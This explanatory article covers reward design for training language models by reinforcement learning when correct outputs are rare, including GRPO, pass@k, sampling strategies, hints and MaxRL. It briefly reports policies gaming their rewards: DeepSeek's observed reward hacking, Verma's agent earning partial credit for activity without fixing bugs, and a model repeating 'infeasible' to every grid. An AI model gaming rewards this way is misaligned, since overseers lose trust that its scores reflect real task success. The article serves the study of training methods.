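# Reward design for generative models when wrong outputs far outnumber right ones

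## How sequence generators are trained by reward, and why wrong outputs dominate

Reward design is the choice of how to score a generative model's outputs during training. A training algorithm uses the scores to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The choice is hardest for models that produce long sequences, such as prose, computer programs or the action lists of software agents, because a long sequence can go wrong in many places. Many developers score correct outputs 1 and incorrect ones 0. This works well while the model succeeds fairly often, but when it rarely succeeds, almost every output scores 0, and researchers disagree about how much more the model can learn from its failures.

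### Generation and imitation

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the prompt and all the tokens so far as input and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output y for a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

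π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs.

Before using any reward, developers train the model to imitate text that people wrote. They adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of each token that came next in the text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) writes the loss as the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the true tokens, so the loss falls as the model assigns the real text a higher probability. Pretraining does this on a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning repeats it on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. Imitation teaches the model grammar, many facts, the idioms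 of programming languages and the format of a helpful reply.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining supplies only positive examples of fluent language, with no statement labelled false. Imitating these examples does lower some probabilities, because the probabilities at each step must sum to one and raising that of the true token lowers the rest. But the size of each reduction depends on how probable the alternative already was. The data doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a fatal bug, so training lowers the probability of both in the same way.

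A second gap is that during imitation the model always continues text that a person wrote, while in use it continues its own. An early mistake then leads to contexts that training never covered. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, discusses this mismatch under its usual name, exposure bias. Training by reward addresses both gaps because the model trains on its own outputs, and some of them get a bad score.

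### Counting wrong outputs and weighing them

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, sequences of 100 tokens. Suppose that 10²⁴ of them solve some programming task. Then only one sequence in 10⁴⁴⁶ is correct, and a generator that picked tokens uniformly at random would almost certainly never find one.

The large number of wrong outputs does not by itself explain why they dominate, because a trained model does not sample sequences uniformly. Nearly all of those 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences are gibberish, and the model gives them almost no probability even in total. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, divides the plausible strings into errors and valid strings. It defines a model's error rate as the total probability the model places on the errors, regardless of how many there are.

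Spelling and birthdays show that a larger number of possible wrong outputs does not always make a model err more often. A page has vastly more misspelled versions than correctly spelled ones, yet, as OpenAI notes, large pretrained models rarely misspell, because spelling follows consistent patterns that a model can learn. A person's birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, but models still get birthdays wrong when the date was rare or absent in the training text, because no pattern links a name to a date.

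The quantity that matters for training is thus the success rate p, the probability that an output sampled for a given prompt is correct. It is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct outputs y, of which there may be many, because very different programs can compute the same function. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured p for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written Python problems called HumanEval. Among the three problems printed in the paper, Codex's success rate was 0.9 for adding one to every element of a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string whose letters had been rotated in groups of three. These rates differ by a factor of 180, although the space of possible programs is equally enormous for each problem.

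The probability p of a correct output tends to be small on hard tasks, partly because longer outputs leave more room for error. If each token had an independent 99 per cent chance of being acceptable, and one bad token made the whole output wrong, an output of 100 tokens would succeed 37 per cent of the time and an output of 1,000 tokens about four times in 100,000. Real models do better than this rough calculation suggests, because many errors are harmless and a model can sometimes correct itself later.

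Another reason is that producing a valid output is, in a certain sense, harder than recognising one. Kalai and colleagues turn a pretrained model into a classifier by treating a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test the classifier on an even mixture of valid text and errors drawn uniformly at random. For a model trained on error-free text they prove that

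error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid strings and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. The count of wrong outputs does come in here after all. When errors far outnumber valid strings, the term |V|/|E| almost vanishes, and whatever the model cannot tell apart returns roughly doubled as errors in what it generates. The theorem concerns pretrained models, and it gives a floor under the error rate, with no promise about how close to the floor a given model will come.

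### Rollouts, verifiers and pass@k

In training by reward, the current policy generates one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt. A verifier, which is any program or model that decides whether an output is acceptable, then checks each rollout. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the two standard cases: comparison with a known answer in mathematics, and a suite of tests in programming. The verifier's decision sets the correctness reward, r = 1 for a correct final output and r = 0 for an incorrect one. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes it as the standard approach to training language models after pretraining. "Correct" here means correct as far as the verifier can detect. For example, HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and a program can pass them all and still be wrong on an untested input.

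A single success rate does not show how much repeated sampling would help, so researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The string-decoding problem, with p = 0.005, has a pass@100 of about 39 per cent. In practice p is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into that formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

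pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample draws that contain no correct output. With this estimator, and n = 200, a Codex model that solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval at one sample per problem solved 70.2 per cent at 100. The second figure presupposes someone or something that can pick the working program out of the hundred, which the tests do here and which an ordinary user often cannot.

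### The policy gradient

A test suite offers no slope to follow. A tiny change to a model's parameters leaves the test result of a given program exactly as it was, so ordinary calculus cannot trace a path from the reward back to the parameters. The policy gradient gets round this by working with the probabilities of the outputs. The expected reward on a prompt is the sum, over all outputs, of π(y | x) times r(y), and only the first factor depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the expected reward J is itself an average over samples:

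∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the output y more probable. The algorithm samples rollouts and, for each one, takes a step in this direction scaled by its reward. With a correctness reward, J is the success rate p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that imitation-style training would maximise log p instead, and that the two objectives behave very differently when p is small.

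In this raw form, a failed rollout has no effect because its reward of zero multiplies the rest of its term in the update. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward, and use the difference r − b, called the advantage, in place of r. A correct rollout now has a positive advantage and an incorrect one a negative advantage, so the update lowers the probability of outputs that failed. This downward part of the update is called the negative gradient. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output reduces the noise from one batch of samples to the next without changing the average update, since the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is zero.

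### GRPO

An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), obtains its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the reward, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and computes each advantage from the group's own rewards:

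Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek's researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 outputs for each. A learned reward model scored the outputs. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

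*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the core of GRPO step by step from the policy gradient and draws out two properties. First, when the only reward comes at the end of the output, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or filler. Second, the advantages within a group always sum to zero, so the update depends only on how rollouts of the same prompt compare with one another.

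The full method also uses two older copies of the policy, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes. The old policy is the recent version that generated the current group. GRPO compares the probability of each output under the new and old policies, and once their ratio passes a set limit in the intended direction, that output stops moving the policy further. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually from the start of training by reward. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the policy close to the reference model. Lambert reports that many projects with verifiable rewards now switch this penalty off.

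### Eight attempts at a median

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or None if the list is empty. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values when the length is even. The policy produces eight rollouts, and the verifier tests each on odd-length lists, even-length lists and an empty list.

| Rollouts | Result under test | Reward | GRPO advantage |
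|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Do not parse, so Python cannot run them | 0 | −0.38 |
| 2 | Crash on an empty list | 0 | −0.38 |
| 3 | Return a wrong value for even-length lists | 0 | −0.38 |
| 1 | Passes every test | 1 | +2.65 |

The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The passing program's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure's is −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. (Some software divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which would give advantages of about +2.47 and −0.35.) The estimator above gives a pass@1 of 12.5 per cent and a pass@4 of 50 per cent. If the eighth program had also failed, every advantage would have been zero.

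All seven failing programs receive −0.38. This includes both a program with a missing bracket and one that is right on every list except the empty one, although a reward with more than two values could score them differently. Every part of a program also gets the same credit. The two programs that crash on an empty list correctly average the middle values of an even-length list, but the update lowers the probability of that correct line along with the rest of the program. The passing program contains much the same line and raises its probability with seven times the weight, so the line becomes more likely overall, but this correction depends on having a passing program in the group.

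## What rare success does to the learning signal

If the one passing median program had failed too, GRPO would have left the policy unchanged. Both the chance that every program in a group fails and the strength of the update when one passes depend on the success rate p and the group size G.

### Groups with no correct rollout

Each rollout fails with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, so all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, this is about 92 per cent. A batch of 64 such prompts uses 512 rollouts, and on average only about five groups contain a success. Even with 64 rollouts per prompt, 53 per cent of groups contain no success, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 300 rollouts.

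A group in which every rollout is correct also gives no update, because all the rewards again equal their mean. The share of groups that give no update is therefore pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. At a group size of eight, 44 per cent of groups would be all correct or all wrong.

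Training on software repair loses even more. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 14 and 32 billion parameters to fix bugs, using batches of 64 tasks with eight rollouts each. On average, only 25.9 of the 64 groups in a batch contained both a pass and a failure for the smaller model, and 30.9 for the larger.

### The size of the update

Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Substituting these into the GRPO formula gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each incorrect one −√(k/(G − k)). Now let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the correct rollouts, which is the direction that makes them more probable, and let s₋ be the same average over the incorrect ones. Multiplying each rollout's direction by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

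update = σ (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for the first step on a fresh group, apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The update points from the failures towards the successes, and σ scales its length.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
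| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

A group with one success has two thirds of the multiplier of an evenly split group. The larger loss occurs because hard prompts rarely produce even one success. The average σ across sampled groups falls from about 0.46 at p = 0.5 to 0.026 at p = 0.01, a factor of eighteen.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation already reduces how much of the learning signal is lost when success is rare. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, multiplies the same difference by σ², so a group with one success in eight gets 44 per cent of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66 per cent under GRPO. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in the Big-Math data, the division raises the share of the gradient going to very hard and very easy prompts from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

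The extra weight on a rare success is useful only if the success wasn't luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lone correct rollout among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it. In a training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, they found that 24 per cent had an integer from −10 to 10 as the answer. If a model solved such a problem by reasoning 1 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one of those 21 integers at random, more than four in five of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

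To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a rule that gives every correct rollout the same advantage. On four benchmarks with small sets of possible answers, average accuracy was 43.1 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent under GRPO. On four benchmarks with open answers, it was almost the same under both methods. This fits the explanation, but the model is very small, and the rule also changes the weighting of groups with many successes.

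### How much one label can convey

Information theory gives another measure of the loss. A label with two possible values conveys, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity called its entropy. At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.08 bits. Failures are so predictable at the lower rate that each conveys only 0.014 bits, while a success conveys 6.6. Zhu and colleagues compare the entropy with three other measures of a group's signal, including the number of pairs that match a correct rollout with an incorrect one. A group of eight has 7 such pairs with one success and 16 with four. All four measures peak at a success rate of one half, which the paper treats as the best rate for the reward signal and not as proof that medium-hard prompts make the best curriculum.

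Entropy also separates two losses that are easy to confuse: successes are few, and the reward treats all failures alike. Suppose the verifier reported what kind of failure occurred. The entropy of its report would be

H(p) + (1 − p) × (entropy of the kinds of failure)

If failures split evenly among syntax errors, crashes and wrong values, then at a success rate of p = 0.01 the type of failure provides 1.57 bits on average per output, about nineteen times as much information as whether the output is correct. A correctness reward discards the failure type at every success rate, but the loss matters most when correctness provides almost no information. More rollouts produce more successes but don't distinguish between types of failure. That takes a finer verifier, which doesn't add successes.

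Bits measure how unpredictable a label is, not how useful it is. A verifier that reported whether a program had an even number of characters would add nearly one bit per rollout but teach the model nothing about medians. The update also depends on the program itself, so a single success raises the probability of every token in a complete working program.

### Noise in the gradient

A handful of successes may still be too few to show which way the parameters should move. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, prove a limit for the plain policy gradient without a baseline, using rollouts from a fixed policy. Choose any direction in parameter space, and let Z be the component of one rollout's contribution, r ∇ log π(y | x), along that direction. Every failure has Z = 0. It follows that

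- the mean of Z is p times its mean among successes;
- the mean of Z² is p times its mean among successes.

Define the signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the mean of Z divided by the square root of the mean of Z². The factors of p combine to p/√p = √p. What remains is a mean divided by a root mean square, both taken over successes only, and this can never exceed 1. Therefore

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √p

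At p = 0.01 the ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging N independent rollouts improves it by a factor of √N, so N must be at least on the order of 1/p, here about 100, to tell whether the parameters should move forwards or backwards along a single direction. N may need to be far higher, because the ratio reaches its bound only when all successful rollouts push the parameters the same way along that direction.

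A baseline barely changes this. Subtracting p from every reward does not change the mean of Z, but it reduces the weight on successes to 1 − p and adds noise from the failures. The same steps then give a bound of √p/(1 − p), or 0.101 at p = 0.01.

| Success rate p | Chance that all 8 rollouts fail | Average σ | Entropy of a label (bits) | Upper limit √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.464 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
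| 0.1 | 43% | 0.209 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Song and colleagues describe another limit, which more sampling cannot remove. In a simplified model with a fixed output layer, successful rollouts may provide almost no gradient along some directions of the internal representation. Training on correctness alone then hardly moves the model along those directions, even when the gradient is computed exactly. They therefore argue for training on written criticism, which can provide a gradient along those directions.

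### The base model's coverage of correct outputs

All these quantities depend initially on the model's success rate after pretraining. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) summarise this rate as response coverage, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model produces an output with the highest possible reward. This is the expected number of samples needed to find such an output, so a smaller value is better. Hard prompts dominate the average. A model with success rates of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.001 on another has a mean success rate of about 25 per cent but a coverage of 501.

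Training can be slow even when the base model starts with good coverage. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model produces the best output at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training first drives the probability of that output down to almost nothing, even though the average reward rises throughout. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause, and a KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent it.

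Suppose a policy produces a perfect program with probability 0.1, a near miss with probability 0.8 and a useless program with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.82. In the simplest policy, which stores one adjustable score per output, the gradient changes each score by the output's probability times its advantage. The perfect program's score rises by 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and the near miss's by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. The near miss's score rises so much more that the perfect program becomes slightly less likely, despite its higher reward.

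The collapse can occur only when the reward has intermediate values, as with partial credit. A right-or-wrong reward avoids it on a single prompt because the average reward is then the probability of a correct output, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Huang and colleagues prove that some algorithms avoid the collapse by repeatedly resetting the reference model in the KL penalty to the latest policy.

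Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study how many verifier calls are needed to train a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer probability α, a variant of the policy gradient can bring the probability close to 1 with a number of calls proportional to 1/α. To push the average error below ε, training must succeed on all but about a fraction ε of prompts, so the number of calls depends on the value of α that only a fraction ε of prompts fall below. The paper also proves a lower bound: in the worst case, no algorithm with the same base model and verifier can use substantially fewer calls.

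A base model that does no better than random guessing has α = 10⁻²⁰ for an answer of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten. Learning would then take on the order of 10²⁰ calls to a verifier that checks only the finished answer. If the verifier instead checked the partial answer after every symbol, the number of calls would fall to the order of 10 × 20 = 200, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms for the difficulty of the learning problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the released model Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 competition problems. The released model put more probability on correct answers over most of the range of difficulty, but both models failed completely on the hardest problems.

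### Few good outputs and late rewards

Long outputs are hard to train with rewards because few of them are correct and the reward comes only at the end. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) separate these two difficulties in a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent chooses a series of velocities and receives a reward for finishing near a target, minus a penalty for effort. A smaller target makes good endpoints rarer, and more time steps spread the credit for the final reward over more actions.

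Learning was slow mainly because success was rare. When the agent's typical endpoint started well outside the target, learning time grew exponentially with the square of the distance and with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps had almost no effect. The late reward only added a final phase of learning, in which the agent could already reach the target and straightened its path to save effort.

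Length may still be harmful for a language model. Vastola and Rajan average over many episodes, which removes the sampling noise, and they scale the starting policy so that extra steps do not spread the endpoints more widely. Extra steps in their problem also add no new conditions for success, whereas every extra symbol in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's problem has to be right. Long answers are hard to learn there because correct ones are rare, and checking each symbol helps by replacing one very rare event with 20 fairly common ones.

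Vastola and Rajan also found that learning avoids the exponential slowdown when the targets vary widely between episodes. The agent's weights temporarily grow, its endpoints spread out, and some of them land near a target. Learning time then grows only polynomially. A varied set of prompts might help a language model in a similar way, but their result does not establish this.

### Rare success in training runs

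In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-valued reward on puzzles with very different starting success rates. The model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, generated videos of solutions to mazes, FlowFree (joining coloured endpoints with paths that do not cross) and Sokoban (pushing boxes onto target squares). After supervised training on solution videos, they trained the model with groups of 16 and a reward of 1 only for a complete solution. Over 1,000 steps, the success rate rose from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent on mazes, but only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent on FlowFree. They report that the reward also gave little useful signal on Sokoban, where the model started at 2.9 per cent, but they give no training curve.

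The model could improve on FlowFree, since a reward with partial credit for features such as connected paths brought its success rate to 7.9 per cent. All-fail groups do not fully explain the stall, because if every puzzle had a success rate of 2.4 per cent, about a third of the groups of 16 would contain a solution. The successes may have clustered on a few easy puzzles, leaving most groups without a solution, or the occasional successes may have given too noisy a gradient.

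Training can still raise accuracy when a model rarely succeeds at first. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on three kinds of logic puzzle. Accuracy on one of them, Binary Matrix, rose from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent. Accuracy on another, which asks for the shortest path through a grid, rose from 3.4 to 38.5 per cent, but they observed that the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. That answer is correct when no path exists, so some of the gain may have come from repeating it.

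*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure in a software-repair experiment. A 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. It issued commands in an isolated environment and received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed. Within 30 steps, the entropy of the model's token choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma suggests that the model defaulted to a safe, short output because it could not succeed at the task. The identity for σ complicates that account. Groups in which every attempt fails have no effect on the model through the reward, and this run had no KL penalty or entropy term, so the change must have come from the few groups with mixed results.

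Over five further versions, Verma changed the loss, the learning rate and the reward, adding partial credit for signs of activity such as running commands and making edits. The last version was stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the average reward stayed flat at about 0.18, and only about 5 per cent of rollouts passed any test. By then rewards varied within nearly every group, so the original shortage of signal was gone, but the new signal favoured signs of activity over fixing the bug.

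Verma attributes the stall to training this model on a small set of tasks with rare successes, not to a general limit on models of that size. The software repair runs by Zhu and colleagues support that reading. Their own 14-billion-parameter model, trained on a different set of tasks with a plain pass-or-fail reward, peaked around step 300 at 27.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. About 40 per cent of its groups contained both a pass and a failure.

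## The case for a plain right-or-wrong reward with better sampling

Verma's partial credit for running commands and making edits shows the danger of a richer reward, because a policy can earn that credit without fixing the bug. Defenders of the plain correctness reward keep it and change what the policy samples. They argue that a checked final answer is hard to game and needs no labels for intermediate steps, and that choosing better prompts and starting points can make success less rare.

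*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes a well-known version of this argument. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The researchers rejected neural reward models, both for final answers and for single steps, because they had observed reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining the reward models would have taken a great deal of computing power. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, this is weak evidence about tasks on which success is rare, because the model was already right 15.6 per cent of the time at the start.

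The final R1 model also had to write and converse well, which no simple rule can check, so DeepSeek added learned reward models. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the same reason for a rule-based reward and shows how much preparation a simple rule can need. The researchers rewrote questions so that every answer was an integer. An answer of the form (a + √b)/c, for example, became a + b + c. Integers are easy to compare, but small ones are easy to guess, the weakness that Wang and colleagues exposed.

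### Discarding and reallocating rollouts

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts and discards groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct. It updates the policy only once the batch is full of mixed groups. When the researchers added this step to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the last of several successive changes, so the eight-point gain may depend on the earlier ones.

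Dynamic sampling fills the batch without raising the success rate. At p = 0.01 and eight rollouts per prompt, filling a batch with 64 mixed groups requires sampling about 830 groups, or 6,600 rollouts. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because the longest outputs usually determine how long generation takes. But *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in eight settings, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and in every setting DAPO either used more rollouts than plain GRPO to reach the same accuracy or never reached it.

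Developers of leading models often keep such details of their training secret, as DAPO's researchers complained in 2025. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on an openly released model for business use, does describe them. The developers trained the model with a modified form of DAPO, and their refinement of dynamic sampling cut the average time per training step by 53 per cent.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Pilot-Commit, tries each prompt with a few rollouts before deciding whether to draw more. In one configuration it draws 16 pilot rollouts for each of 384 prompts, keeps up to 128 prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5 and 75 per cent, and draws 48 more rollouts for each. The range extends further below 50 per cent than above it because hard prompts tend to move towards 50 per cent as the policy improves, and the variance of the reward is greatest there. With 64 or 128 rollouts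 per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy, but with 16 per prompt it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many.

These savings come largely from avoiding prompts that are currently too hard or too easy. A prompt with p = 0.01 has about a 1 per cent chance of passing the pilot, which requires two successes in 16 attempts. Pilot-Commit postpones such prompts to a later pass through the data, when training on other problems may have made them easier.

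Prompts that the model has already mastered can also cause much of the waste. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call external software tools and found that only about 20 per cent of prompts gave any signal. For most of training, a prompt that the model solved in every rollout had a probability above 0.8 of staying solved in the next pass. They therefore skip such prompts for a pass or two and generate no rollouts for them.

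### Steering the pass rate towards one half

A trainer can also change a prompt's difficulty by changing where the attempt begins. Zhu and colleagues did this with a method called Prefix Sampling in the software-repair runs described earlier. If one or two of eight rollouts succeed, the method replays the opening steps of a successful rollout and lets the policy continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failed rollout, and the policy has to recover from it. A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part to keep the new attempts' success rate near 50 per cent. Only the tokens the policy generates after the replayed part count towards the update.

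The 14-billion-parameter model reached the earlier run's best score at step 170 instead of step 300, in half the total time. It went on to solve 29.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the earlier run's best of 27.4 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model matched its own baseline's best score 1.55 times as fast.

Head starts on hard problems explain only a small part of the gain, at least in mathematics. When Zhu and colleagues switched off the handicaps on easy problems for a 4-billion-parameter model, training reached its target 1.13 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.92 times for the full method. Prefix Sampling also discards groups in which every attempt fails, because they contain no successful opening to replay.

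Separate evidence supports the target itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that prompts of medium difficulty gave the best average results for all three models tested when the number of rollouts was equal. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

### Hints that the trainer withdraws

If the policy never solves a problem, the starting point must come from outside the policy. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses a written reference solution. The method, RGPO, splits the solution into N pieces and trains without hints on the first pass through the data. The next pass reveals one more piece if every rollout on a problem failed, and one fewer if any succeeded.

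For each problem that has a hint, the policy makes attempts both with and without it. When a hinted attempt scores higher than all the unhinted ones, RGPO trains the policy to produce that output from the original prompt alone. Training on the hinted prompt would teach the policy to rely on a hint that users will not supply.

Suppose the policy makes K unhinted attempts with success rate p, and then Kₕ hinted attempts with success rate s. The chance of at least one success is

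1 − (1 − p)ᴷ (1 − s)^Kₕ

If all K + Kₕ attempts are made without hints, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(K + Kₕ). Using hints for Kₕ of them raises that chance exactly when a hinted attempt is more likely to succeed than an unhinted one (s > p). With four attempts of each kind, p = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the chance is 61 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for eight unhinted attempts. Finding a correct output this way doesn't show that the policy can learn to produce it without the hint.

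Phan and colleagues tested that question in a simulation where some reference solutions were faulty. GRPO solved none of the hard problems after three passes, while RGPO solved 99.5 per cent of unseen ones without hints. A policy trained to imitate the references directly reached 12.8 per cent, because it learned their errors too. A policy that always saw the full solution copied the answer, and scored 1 per cent, the chance level, once the hints were removed. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter language model averaged 26.8 per cent after training with RGPO, 19.7 per cent after training with GRPO and 16.1 per cent before training.

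This weakens one argument for the plain reward. The reward still needs only a final answer, but the hints require a worked solution for every problem the policy gets stuck on.

### Maximising the logarithm of success

Once a rare success turns up, the trainer must decide how much weight to give it. Ordinary training follows the gradient of p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes to follow the gradient of log p, which by the chain rule is

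∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

A prompt with p = 0.01 therefore has a weight of 100, and one with p = 0.5 a weight of 2. The logarithm also has a standard expansion in powers of the failure rate:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k samples all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Taking the gradient of each term gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary training keeps only the first term. The later terms favour prompts that the policy solves occasionally, because repeated attempts help most on these. The two formulas agree because the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p. The factor k cancels, and the series 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … sums to 1/p.

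MaxRL takes a one-line code change, dividing r − mean by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO.

With a finite group, the average weight on ∇p stays below 1/p, because a group whose outputs are all wrong still gives no update. The table below shows the average weight for each method, calculated from the method's formula.

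| Success rate p | Ordinary objective | GRPO, 8 rollouts | MaxRL, 8 rollouts | Exact log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 100 |

More rollouts bring MaxRL closer to the exact objective. Its creators found that, in maze experiments, GRPO with 128 rollouts per prompt did worse than MaxRL with 16. They also trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and MaxRL improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. MaxRL gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does, so it also reinforces them more strongly when they are lucky guesses.

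*ANCORA* (2026) later used the objective in self-play, where a model learns to pose problems, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built on the same objective.

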